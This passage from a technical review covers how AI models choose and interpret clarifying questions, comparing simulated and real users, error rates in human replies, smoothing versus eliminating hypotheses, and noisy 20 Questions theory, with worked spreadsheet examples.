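The researchers also raised the rate of dismissive replies in steps from 30 to 90 per cent, using the smaller model. Systems that simply prompted a model to reason and then ask or answer got visibly worse, while REVOIR and the information-gain version did not. The paper presents these results as evidence that REVOIR tolerates an inaccurate user model.

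Dismissive replies are a mild test, however, because they don't point towards the wrong goal. An assistant that recognises them has only wasted a question. If 20 per cent of users dismissed "Should any rows be removed?", the question's gain would fall from 0.71 bits to 0.57. If 20 per cent instead gave the wrong reply of the two, while the answer model still assigned wrong replies a probability of 5 per cent, the gain would fall to 0.08 bits.

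REVOIR's score also had little room to fall in this task. With an attentive user, the smaller Llama model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.537 when REVOIR asked about two questions first. The same model scored only 0.619 even when it saw the correct answer and just had to rephrase it. If every reply had been useless, REVOIR's score would probably have dropped by about 0.04. A stable score with an inattentive user is therefore weak evidence that the answer model predicts replies well.

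The paper also describes a small check of the simulator against people. Nine members of a university read recorded conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini was the assistant. They knew what the user had meant by the original question and judged whether the final answer would have been satisfactory. The researchers dropped one person's responses. People and the simulator agreed on 72 of 89 conversations, or 81 per cent.

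| | Simulator accepted | Simulator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 64 | 10 |
| People rejected | 7 | 8 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a simulator that accepted every answer would have agreed with people 74 times. Acceptance was a fairly good sign that people would be satisfied, but people agreed with only 8 of the simulator's 18 rejections.

The check also concerns the end of the conversation. The replies to clarifying questions were already in the transcripts, and the participants did not judge whether a person would have given them. To check answer likelihoods, researchers would have to show people a goal and a question and collect their replies. With 20 people for each pair of goal and question, the standard error of each observed probability would be at most 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect that a prediction of 0.99 is wrong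 when the true probability is 0.70. The paper describes evaluation with real users as an important next step.

### Training a questioner against one answerer

The choice of simulated user matters even more if the assistant learns from that user. Hartmann and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid BED-LLM's long calculation at every turn. Their method, ASIG, trains a language model to write informative questions directly, so the model needs no list of hypotheses or table of predicted replies when someone uses it.

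During training, the model plays 20 Questions with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which stays fixed and can reply only "Yes", "No" or "Correct". The reward has two parts. The first is the question's expected information gain, which a program calculates as in BED-LLM, from the questioner's own hypotheses and predicted replies. The second is a game score, counted over three turns, that adds 5 points for a correct guess and subtracts 1 for every other turn. Training starts with the game score alone because the untrained model rarely made specific guesses.

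ASIG more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals and plants, two categories that were not in the training games. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both models ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM.

This training could teach the questioner some wrong lessons about people:

- The information reward treats overconfident predictions as if they were correct. In the spreadsheet example, asking about length would earn 0.92 and asking about rows only 0.71. The game reward could correct this only if the simulated user answered as people do.
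- The simulated user can't say "I don't know" or "sometimes". If the questioner asks whether an animal lives in groups, it always gets a clear yes or no, so it has no reason to avoid questions that people would find hard to answer.
- The questioner may learn the simulated user's mistakes. If that model always denies that a seahorse is a fish, the questioner will win more games by treating a no as a sign of a seahorse. Lee and colleagues' questioner presumably learned habits of this kind from its answerer.

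Errors that ASIG learns in training would also be harder to correct than errors in BED-LLM. A designer can replace BED-LLM's answer model with a better one without changing the rest of the system, but ASIG's training changes the questioner's weights, so the designer would have to retrain the questioner.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested the trained models on MediQ, a set of simulated medical consultations. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent and the larger one's from 54.1 to 54.2. The smaller model made confident wrong diagnoses less often than before, and the larger one slightly more often. The same Qwen model that had answered the training questions played the patient, working from a patient's record. Although the subject was new, the test therefore cannot show whether the questioner had adapted to how that model answers.

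### Answers that people have already given

Researchers can test the method on real answers without recruiting anyone if many people have already answered the same long list of questions. The program hides one person's answers, then repeatedly chooses a question and reveals that person's recorded answer. After a few questions, it predicts the answers that are still hidden. If the chosen questions lead to better predictions than the same number of random ones, they were more informative about that person.

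With this design, nobody has to know or describe the person's true goal, because the remaining answers take the place of the hypothesis. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) treat uncertainty this way in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*. They use a *meta-learned* language model, trained on many related cases so that it can adapt to a new one after a few observations. The model simulates future answers, and the system chooses questions that should reduce its uncertainty about them.

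Wang and colleagues applied the method to 20 Questions, where the unknown is a hidden object, and to opinion polling and student assessment, where it is a person's opinions or knowledge. They report that it consistently did better than the alternatives at identifying what was still unknown and at improving later predictions. A model trained on related cases can also learn how answers to different questions are correlated in a population, which addresses a weakness of prompting a general-purpose model.

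A dataset such as Twin-2K-500 would also suit a test of prompted answer models. An assistant could choose ten of the 412 available questions for each person, then predict that person's answers to the 88 questions held out for testing. Running the test once with real answers to the ten questions and once with simulated ones would show how much the simulation inflates the result.

Recorded answers limit the assistant to questions that are on the list, whereas BED-LLM writes its own. People also gave these answers in a survey, not in a conversation with an assistant that was trying to help. Some replies may be missing too, and *Who to Ask and What to Ask*, which studies how to choose both the questions and the respondents in a group, points out that existing methods do not adapt when this happens.

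### Studies with live participants

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) reports user studies of a system called OPEN. A language model first lists features that might affect a person's preferences. A program then uses Bayesian experimental design to choose an informative comparison between options, and the language model turns it into an ordinary question. In the studies, OPEN outperformed existing methods based on either language models or experimental design.

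The language model in OPEN does not predict the replies. Choudhury and colleagues describe the answer model as a linear Bradley–Terry model, which for two options is the same softmax formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for robot movements:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

Here v is the value of an option, and a hypothesis is again a set of weights on features. Suppose two films differ only in that one is violent. If a person's weight for violence is −2, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that they prefer the non-violent film. If the weight is 0, the chance is 50 per cent. If the two weights are equally likely, asking the person which film they prefer should give 0.13 bits of information about their weight.

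OPEN's success is therefore evidence that expected information gain can select useful questions for people, and that a language model can write features and questions well enough for this purpose, but not that a language model can simulate the answers. The same is true of several earlier studies with people.

| Study | Source of the predicted replies | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Annotators' counts and a neural network | Asking questions raised accuracy by over 90% |
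| Bıyık and colleagues | A formula for human choice | People found the questions easier to answer than those from volume removal |
| Keh and colleagues | A model that answers questions about images | 83% of targets identified among random photographs, 73% among similar ones |
| Handa and colleagues | A formula over features from a language model | Better than existing methods |

Two of these studies also indicate how much performance drops when people replace a simulator. Keh and colleagues' system did 10 percentage points worse with people than with a simulator, on both random and similar photographs. The samples were small, so part of the drop could be chance. Yu and colleagues' questions more than doubled accuracy with a simulator, a slightly larger improvement than with people. Both studies used a simulator separate from the answer model, so the drop could be larger for a system tested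 only against its own predictions.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) also worked with live users in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They prompted a language model to ask about the person's preferences, given the conversation so far, but did not score questions by predicted replies. Users reported that answering the model's questions took less effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples, and that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

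That last finding is a problem for any simulated answer. A hypothesis describes what the user wants before the question, but the question can change that. If the assistant asks "Should I keep a copy of the deleted rows?", the spreadsheet's owner may realise that a copy would be useful. No description of the owner's earlier goal would reliably predict that they would say yes.

### A test that would settle the matter

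A decisive test needs people with their own goals. Each participant could bring a messy spreadsheet, answer the assistant's questions about it, and then choose among finished versions, one for each hypothesis about their goal, or reject them all. Their choice would reveal what they wanted. Half could also write down their goal before the questions, which would show how often the questions changed their minds.

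At each turn, the assistant would write a list of candidate questions, and a program would choose one using a method randomly assigned to the participant. The methods could be expected information gain, reply entropy, the language model's own judgement and a random draw from the list. Every group would use the same procedures for writing questions and interpreting replies, so any difference in success would come from the choice of questions. Participants should be able to answer in their own words or say that they don't know, because a test that allowed only yes or no answers would miss some of the errors it is meant to find.

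Before each question, the program would save the predicted probability of every reply under every hypothesis. After the participant revealed the goal, it would calculate the factor by which each reply had changed that goal's probability. The average logarithm of this factor is the actual gain, which researchers can compare with the predicted gain without knowing people's true answer likelihoods. They would need to separately count participants who rejected every version, since their goal was never on the list.

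The group with random questions is essential for this comparison. In the group that used expected information gain, people would answer only the highest-scoring questions, whose scores tend to be too high because of the optimiser's curse. People given random questions would also answer low-scoring ones, which would show whether the ranking is right.

The researchers would then repeat every conversation twice with a simulated user that had the participant's goal, once using a copy of the answer model and once using a model from another family. If questions chosen by expected information gain beat random questions by 20 points with the copy, 15 with the other model and 5 with people, then the usual test, which uses the copy, would overstate the method's advantage by 15 points.

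Such a study would need more people than most of the studies described here. If random questions led to the right spreadsheet 60 per cent of the time and scored questions did so 70 per cent of the time, each group would need about 350 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The main comparison would need only two groups, or about 700 people, and Zhou and colleagues have already recruited 451 people to play customers. With 350 replies to a question like "Should any rows be removed?", the standard error of its actual gain would be about 0.05 bits.

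If scored questions beat random ones with simulated users but not with people, they probably succeeded in simulation because of shared mistakes. If they beat random questions with people but gain less information than predicted, the answer model would be good enough to choose a question but not to decide when to stop asking.

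## What happens when the person's reply is ambiguous or wrong?

A spreadsheet owner who wants duplicates removed may answer no to "Should any rows be removed?", perhaps because they misread the question or clicked the wrong button. They may also reply "I suppose so" or "I'm not sure". An assistant can't prevent such replies, but how it updates its probabilities determines whether it can recover from them.

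### How often people answer wrongly

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, counted the wrong answers that people gave to a shopping assistant. Each participant read the description of an Amazon product, which then disappeared. The assistant tried to find the product by asking whether features were relevant to it, and the participant answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, the assistant showed its 16 best guesses, and the participant could stop at any time.

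For 53 people in the study, the assistant ignored their replies and updated on the correct answers, which it took from the product description. For the other 48, it updated on their replies.

| | Assistant used the correct answers | Assistant used people's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrong replies | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Average questions per product | 11.4 | 21 |
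| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 84% | 66% |

Using people's real replies nearly doubled the number of questions. The comparison is not exact because the groups contained different people, but the difference is large.

A small set of questions received wrong answers almost every time. Zou and colleagues think those questions may have been ambiguous. The error rate stayed about the same throughout a conversation, so tiredness does not explain the errors. Response time was a weak sign of a wrong answer, since the median was 5.1 seconds for wrong answers and 4.7 for correct ones. "Not sure" answers took 8.2 seconds.

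These people were remembering a product the researchers had assigned them, and a reply counted as wrong if it contradicted the product's description. Someone shopping for themselves might remember better but be less certain of the details. The Battleship players described earlier, who had the board in front of them, were wrong 7.5 per cent of the time.

Some questions get no answer. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes a study of question-and-answer websites such as StackExchange, where the original poster, someone else, or nobody might answer a request for clarification. Most of the requests were meant to resolve an ambiguity, and the original poster was very likely to answer those. In other cases, the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software development, gives the example of asking a typical user about the internal state of a cache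 manager, which might help a programmer but which the user could not describe.

### Eliminating hypotheses or lowering their probability

Some systems eliminate every hypothesis that contradicts a reply. If each reply is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the true hypothesis survives n questions with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. It survives ten questions 60 per cent of the time if the error rate is 5 per cent, and 35 per cent of the time if the error rate is 10 per cent.

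If replies can be wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a contradicted hypothesis but does not eliminate it. When two hypotheses imply opposite replies, each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the one it fits by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a wrong reply therefore divides the odds of the true hypothesis by 19, and the next correct reply to such a question restores them. Eliminating contradicted hypotheses amounts to assuming an error rate of zero. A single wrong reply then reduces the true hypothesis's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

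Suppose the owner wants duplicates removed but mistakenly says no when asked about removing rows. The probability of "remove duplicates" falls from 0.25 to 0.025. The assistant then asks, "Does the list contain repeated customers that I should delete?" Users with this goal say yes with probability 0.95, and other users with probability 0.05. A yes raises the probability to 0.33, and another equally strong reply would raise it to 0.90. If the assistant had eliminated "remove duplicates" after the mistaken no, it would be considering only the goals involving fonts and wrong values.

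### What smoothing did for Uncertainty of Thoughts

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that simulates how a conversation might continue, rewards continuations that reduce uncertainty, and uses these rewards to choose the next question. The method asks yes/no questions and eliminates hypotheses according to the replies.

CA-BED, the planning system built by Arnould and colleagues, has a similar structure but uses probabilities. At each turn, it writes three candidate questions, considers each possible reply, and writes three follow-up questions for each reply. With yes/no questions, planning two questions ahead gives (3 × 2)² = 36 possible continuations. The value of a continuation is the total reduction in entropy by the end of it. The value of a reply is the value of its best follow-up question, because the assistant would choose that one. The value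 of a question is the average value of its replies, weighted by their probabilities. Questioning ends when one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8 or when the assistant runs out of turns.

The researchers tested CA-BED on two games in which the assistant knew the list of hypotheses. One was 20 Questions with 111 common animals, objects, places and foods. The other was a set of 100 murder mysteries, each with five suspects whom the assistant could question for up to ten turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 both asked and answered the questions.

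They also tested two versions of Uncertainty of Thoughts, implemented as special cases of CA-BED. One eliminated hypotheses that an answer contradicted. The other kept the yes/no labels but applied *smoothing*, which moves answer likelihoods towards equal probabilities, so that a contradicted hypothesis keeps some probability.

| Method | 20 Questions: success | Average turns | Murder mysteries: success | Average turns |
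|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, elimination | 60.4% | 7.2 | 29.0% | 2.7 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, smoothing | 90.1% | 12.8 | 33.0% | 5.3 |
| The same, without early stopping | 89.2% | 19.8 | 41.0% | 10.0 |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 12.8 | 46.0% | 7.9 |

Direct prompting succeeded in 57.7 per cent of the 20 Questions games and 27.6 per cent of the murder mysteries.

Smoothing alone raised success in 20 Questions by 30 percentage points but added 5.6 turns per game. Some of the extra turns are unavoidable. If every question split the probability evenly and every reply were correct, elimination would find one of 111 objects in about seven questions, while smoothing of the strength used here would need about nine to reach a probability of 0.8 for that object.

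Whenever the elimination method failed, the right answer was not among its three most probable hypotheses, as one would expect if a reply had eliminated it. The true object was in the top three in 60.4 per cent of games, the same as the success rate, and both rates were 29.0 per cent in the murder mysteries. CA-BED ranked the murderer first in 46 per cent of cases but among the top three in 90 per cent.

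The same model predicted the replies and played the user, yet its replies often contradicted its predictions. If a single contradiction caused each loss in 20 Questions, about 7 per cent of the replies must have contradicted the predictions, because 0.93 to the power of 7.2 is about 0.6. People would probably contradict them more often.

It is less clear that CA-BED's graded likelihoods improve on smoothed labels. In 20 Questions, smoothed labels did slightly better with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the questioner, but CA-BED led by 4 points with GPT-5.4-nano and by 7 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three differences could be due to chance. In the murder mysteries, CA-BED led by 13 points, but by only 5 when the smoothed-label version used all ten turns.

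Stopping too early therefore seems to explain much of the gap. With labels, even a weak clue counts as strong evidence. If two clues in a row have labels that fit only one of five suspects, smoothing of this strength raises that suspect's probability from 0.20 to 0.89, which is high enough to end the investigation. A graded likelihood can instead record that a clue is only slightly more probable if that suspect is guilty.

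Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it to name the murderer. It answered correctly for 94.9 per cent of the direct-prompting conversations, but for only 43.0 per cent of CA-BED's. The researchers suggest that direct prompting often asks for confirmation of a specific guess, which makes the conversation easier for another model to interpret. The result does not support the idea that CA-BED's questions drew out more information. Direct prompting may have failed mostly because it used the replies badly.

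The published accounts of CA-BED also differ on whether it makes conversations longer or shorter. The full paper reports an average improvement of 21.8 percentage points over direct prompting, with 1.8 more turns per conversation. A different abstract by Arnould and colleagues, on the ICLR website, reports an improvement of 25 per cent and conversations that were 10.25 per cent shorter.

### The smoothing formula and how much to smooth

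To smooth a likelihood, a program mixes it with an equal share for each of the K possible replies:

p′(r | h, q) = c × p(r | h, q) + (1 − c) / K

The *confidence* c, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the original prediction. CA-BED uses 0.7. For a yes/no question, this changes a probability of 1 to 0.85 and a probability of 0 to 0.15, which amounts to assuming an error rate of 15 per cent.

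The formula in the CA-BED paper adds 1 − c without dividing it by K. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper describes the adjustment as a move towards a uniform baseline, and the printed formula gives likelihoods that do not add up to 1. With two replies and c = 0.7, likelihoods of 1 and 0 become 1.0 and 0.3. Bayes' rule would still produce valid probabilities from these numbers, because their total is the same for every hypothesis, but the reply would count for less, as though the error rate were 23 per cent. Unless the program rescaled the likelihoods, the scores for questions would also be too high, and the error would grow with the number of options. The likelihoods for a four-option question would add up to 1.9, so multiple-choice questions would be unfairly favoured over yes/no questions.

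The right amount of smoothing depends on how often people make mistakes. Suppose a question splits the hypotheses evenly, people answer wrongly with probability ε, and the assistant assumes an error rate of a. Using the measure of actual gain from the discussion of misspecification, the average gain from a reply is

1 + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − a) + ε log₂ a

| True error rate | Assuming 1% | Assuming 5% | Assuming 15% | Most obtainable |
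|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 20% | −0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Assuming that people answer wrongly 15 per cent of the time wastes about a quarter of the information if they never make mistakes. It wastes very little if they are wrong 10 or 20 per cent of the time, and Zou and colleagues' participants were in this range. Assuming a 1 per cent error rate gains more information than assuming 15 per cent if people never make mistakes, about the same if they are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and much less if they are wrong 10 or 20 per cent of the time. Elimination assumes an error rate of 0 per cent, so its loss has no upper limit if people ever make mistakes.

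Using the same value of c for every question is still crude, because vague questions need more smoothing than clear ones. Smoothing also doesn't correct predictions that favor the wrong answer.

In BED-LLM, Choudhury and colleagues handle doubtful replies by discarding a hypothesis if it gives any of the user's replies a probability below 0.2. This protects hypotheses when the answer model is uncertain about the reply, but not when the model confidently predicts one reply and the user gives another by mistake. The threshold also becomes stricter as the number of options increases. With two options, the system rejects a hypothesis only if it clearly favours the other reply. With five, a hypothesis that implies no preference gives each option an average probability of 0.2, so the system could reject it after any reply.

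### The theory of questions with unreliable replies

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam described a version of this problem in his memoir. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions, knowing that one or two of the answers may be lies. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019) cites the memoir, a 1961 paper by Alfréd Rényi, and a later survey subtitled "fifty years of coping with liars".

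If every answer is true, the average number of yes/no questions needed is at least the entropy of the hypotheses, as *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) explains. For 100 equally likely hypotheses, that is 6.6 questions. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, show that if up to k answers may be false, the best strategy needs roughly

H(h) + k Σ p(h) log₂ log₂ (1 / p(h))

With 100 equally likely hypotheses and at most one false answer, this comes to 9.4 questions. Repeating each of seven questions until two answers agree could take up to 15. The better strategy keeps every hypothesis that contradicts no more than one answer, and uses the answers to later questions to identify any false one instead of checking each answer immediately.

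An assistant that eliminates hypotheses could adopt the same rule and discard one only after a second reply contradicts it. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the true hypothesis would then survive ten questions 91 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. With an error rate of 10 per cent, it would survive 74 per cent of the time instead of 35 per cent.

Real users have no fixed limit on their mistakes, so a constant probability of error is often a better model than a maximum number of lies. If errors are independent, the error-rate formula given earlier limits a yes/no reply to 1 − h(ε) bits, called the *capacity*. At the 10 per cent error rate assumed in the Battleship study, the capacity is 0.53 bits, so 100 equally likely hypotheses require about 6.64 / 0.53 = 12.5 questions instead of 6.6. An assistant would need a few more to be nearly certain which hypothesis is correct.

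In 2012, Bruno Jedynak, Peter Frazier and Raphael Sznitman analysed how to choose yes-or-no questions when the answers may be wrong. According to *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013), they proved that when a yes and a no are equally prone to error, always asking about a region that contains exactly half of the probability leaves the least expected entropy after the whole series of questions. The greedy strategy is therefore optimal in this case. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) reports a similar result for questions about preferences. If the assistant can always construct the ideal question, each question removes the same expected amount of entropy, whatever the user has said before.

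The method is a noisy form of binary search. Suppose the hidden number is 60, out of 100, and the player assumes an error rate of 10 per cent. The player first asks whether the number is 50 or less, and the reply is a mistaken yes. Ordinary binary search would then rule out every number above 50, but the noisy version leaves a probability of 10 per cent on the upper half. The player next asks whether the number is 28 or less, 40 or less, and 47 or less, each time dividing the probability as evenly as possible. The three correct replies, all no, raise the probability of the upper half to 18, 32 and then 58 per cent, which outweighs the mistake without repeating the first question.

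Real conversations depart from the theory in several ways. The assistant can choose only from the questions it has thought of, which may not split the probability evenly. The error rate differs between questions, and nobody knows it exactly. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* extends the analysis to unknown error rates and to a model of human error. But the hardest assumption to satisfy is that errors are independent.

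### When repeating a question helps

If an error is a slip, such as a wrong click, repeating the question will usually expose it. If each reply has a 10 per cent chance of being a slip, the majority of three replies is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

A user who misunderstands the question will probably give the same wrong reply each time it is asked. For example, an owner who uses "row" to mean a heading will keep saying that no rows should be removed. If all errors are of this kind and affect 10 per cent of users, three identical replies are still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

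Repeating the question then wastes the user's time and makes the assistant overconfident. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and imply opposite replies. One reply multiplies the odds by 9, which gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.90. An assistant that assumes errors are independent will multiply the odds by 9 for every identical reply and reach 0.999 after three replies. The correct probability is still 0.90, because the repeated replies add no new evidence.

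In Zou and colleagues' study, nearly everyone answered the same few questions wrongly. Slips would not produce that pattern, which suggests that settled misunderstandings are common. Asking a different question is therefore a better check than repeating the first one. The assistant could describe the result ("This would leave 460 of your 500 customers. Is that right?") or show the owner two of the rows it intends to delete. An owner who misunderstood the word "row" can still answer these questions correctly.

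Asking someone else can also help. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) reports that when several people answer questions and make errors independently, the greatest possible reduction in entropy is the sum of their capacities. Two people who each err 10 per cent of the time could provide 1.06 bits by answering one question each. But if both misunderstand the same word, the second reply adds little.

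When a question misleads almost everyone, the best remedy may be to correct the answer model. Suppose 95 per cent of people who want duplicates removed answer no, although the correct reply is yes, and 95 per cent of people who want better formatting answer yes. The question is just as informative as one that everybody understands, provided that the answer model predicts these replies, because the calculation depends on how predictable a reply is under each hypothesis, not on whether it is correct.

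### "I don't know" and "none of the above"

Nearly a tenth of the replies in Zou and colleagues' study were "not sure", so an answer model needs to assign this reply a probability. If the model assigns it zero probability under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule divides by zero when someone answers "not sure".

If a reply such as "I don't know" is equally likely under every hypothesis, it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the assistant should ask another question. But the chance of this reply can depend on what the user wants. Suppose 5 per cent of people who want rows removed would say "I don't know" when asked "Should any rows be removed?", compared with 25 per cent of people who want something else and have not thought about rows. The reply then lowers "remove duplicates" and "remove empty rows" from 0.25 to 0.08 each and raises the other two hypotheses from 0.25 to 0.42 each.

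This inference depends on the accuracy of the two percentages, and language models are poor at estimating how often people express doubt, as the comparisons of simulated and human customers showed. Without data from people, it is safer to use the same probability of "I don't know" for every hypothesis. The assistant may then miss some evidence in that reply, but it will not mistake an error in the percentages for evidence.

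"None of the above" may mean that the user's goal is missing from the list. Suppose this reply has a probability of 0.02 under each of the four hypotheses about the spreadsheet. Bayes' rule then leaves them at 0.25 each, so the reply doesn't change the assistant's beliefs. Adding a fifth hypothesis, "something else", solves this. If it has a prior of 0.1 and "none of the above" has a probability of 0.8 under it, its probability rises to 0.82 after the reply, so the assistant should look for new hypotheses.

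In BED-LLM's film task, option E is always "none of the above". When a user chooses E, the method eliminates every profile under which this option had a probability below 0.2. The language model then writes new profiles that take the reply into account. This is useful because Bayes' rule alone cannot add a profile to the list.

Offering more options can also reduce ambiguity, if the options do not overlap. When Arnould and colleagues allowed CA-BED to ask multiple-choice questions, its success rate in 20 Questions rose from 82.9 to 89.2 per cent, and the average game shortened from 12.8 turns to 8.8. In the murder mysteries, where the model often wrote overlapping options, the success rate fell from 46 to 38 per cent. Each success rate comes from about 100 games, so both changes in success rate could be due to chance, but the four-turn drop in game length is too large to be explained that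 way.

### Turning free text into evidence

Users who can type freely may answer "I suppose so" or "yes, but keep the old orders". The simplest approach is to match the reply to the nearest option and update as if the user had chosen it. This discards any doubt about what the user meant.

A program can keep the doubt by adding up the possible meanings. If w is the text and r the option it may express, then

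p(w | h) = Σ p(r | h) × p(w | r)

Suppose 20 per cent of people who mean yes would say "I suppose so", as would 5 per cent of people who mean no. If the question is "Should any rows be removed?", the probability of this reply is 0.19 when the user wants duplicates removed and 0.06 when the user wants the formatting fixed. The reply is therefore about 3 times as likely from a user who wants duplicates removed, whereas a plain yes is 19 times as likely.

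*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that recommends items such as films by asking users what they like. It uses another kind of graded evidence, a small language model's estimate of how strongly each item's description implies the feature in the question. For example, if a user says yes to "Want to watch a children's movie?", *The Lion King* should get a value close to 1 and *Titanic* a value close to 0.

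PEBOL keeps two running totals for each item, α for evidence that the user would like it and β for evidence against. Both start at 1. A reply with value w adds w to α and 1 − w to β, and the item's expected rating is α / (α + β). Each reply therefore adds exactly one unit of evidence, so one mistake cannot rule out an item. If ten replies should all favour a film, its rating is 11/12 (0.92) when all ten are correct and 10/12 (0.83) when one is completely wrong. The drawback is that a decisive reply also counts for only one unit, so saying "I hate musicals" lowers a musical's rating no more than a lukewarm no would.

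Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL with simulated users on several sets of items and with several noise levels in the replies. After ten turns, it scored up to 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the best system that only prompted a language model. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the item the user wanted, counted as zero if that item was not in the top ten. PEBOL chooses questions by balancing unfamiliar items against promising ones, not by expected information gain, so the result supports how it handles replies only as part of the whole system.

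*LILO* (2025) also separates interpretation from inference. A language model turns the user's written feedback into structured preferences, and a conventional statistical model combines them and selects what to try next. Interpretation errors can still enter the data, but the statistical model tracks uncertainty from one turn to the next.

Researchers who add noise to simulated replies usually make the errors random. Lee and colleagues' answerer had an average error rate of 5 per cent in the game with 10,000 pictures, and REVOIR's inattentive user dismissed questions at random. Smoothing and further questions correct random errors better than other kinds. A harder and more realistic test would have the simulated user answer a few selected questions wrongly every time, as Zou and colleagues' participants did.

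### Whether the person notices the mistake

If a wrong reply leads the assistant to the wrong goal, the user can still object to the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that clarifying questions can make users less likely to object. In their experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, with help from an assistant. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a budget limit.

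The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in other parts.

The researchers planted these faults, and the assistant always followed people's answers to its questions. The experiment therefore does not show how people react when their own wrong answer causes the fault. If they check less carefully in that case too, an assistant that deletes the wrong rows after a misunderstood question may receive no complaint, and its designers may count the conversation as a success. If the assistant showed the owner the rows before deleting them, the owner would have another chance to notice the mistake.
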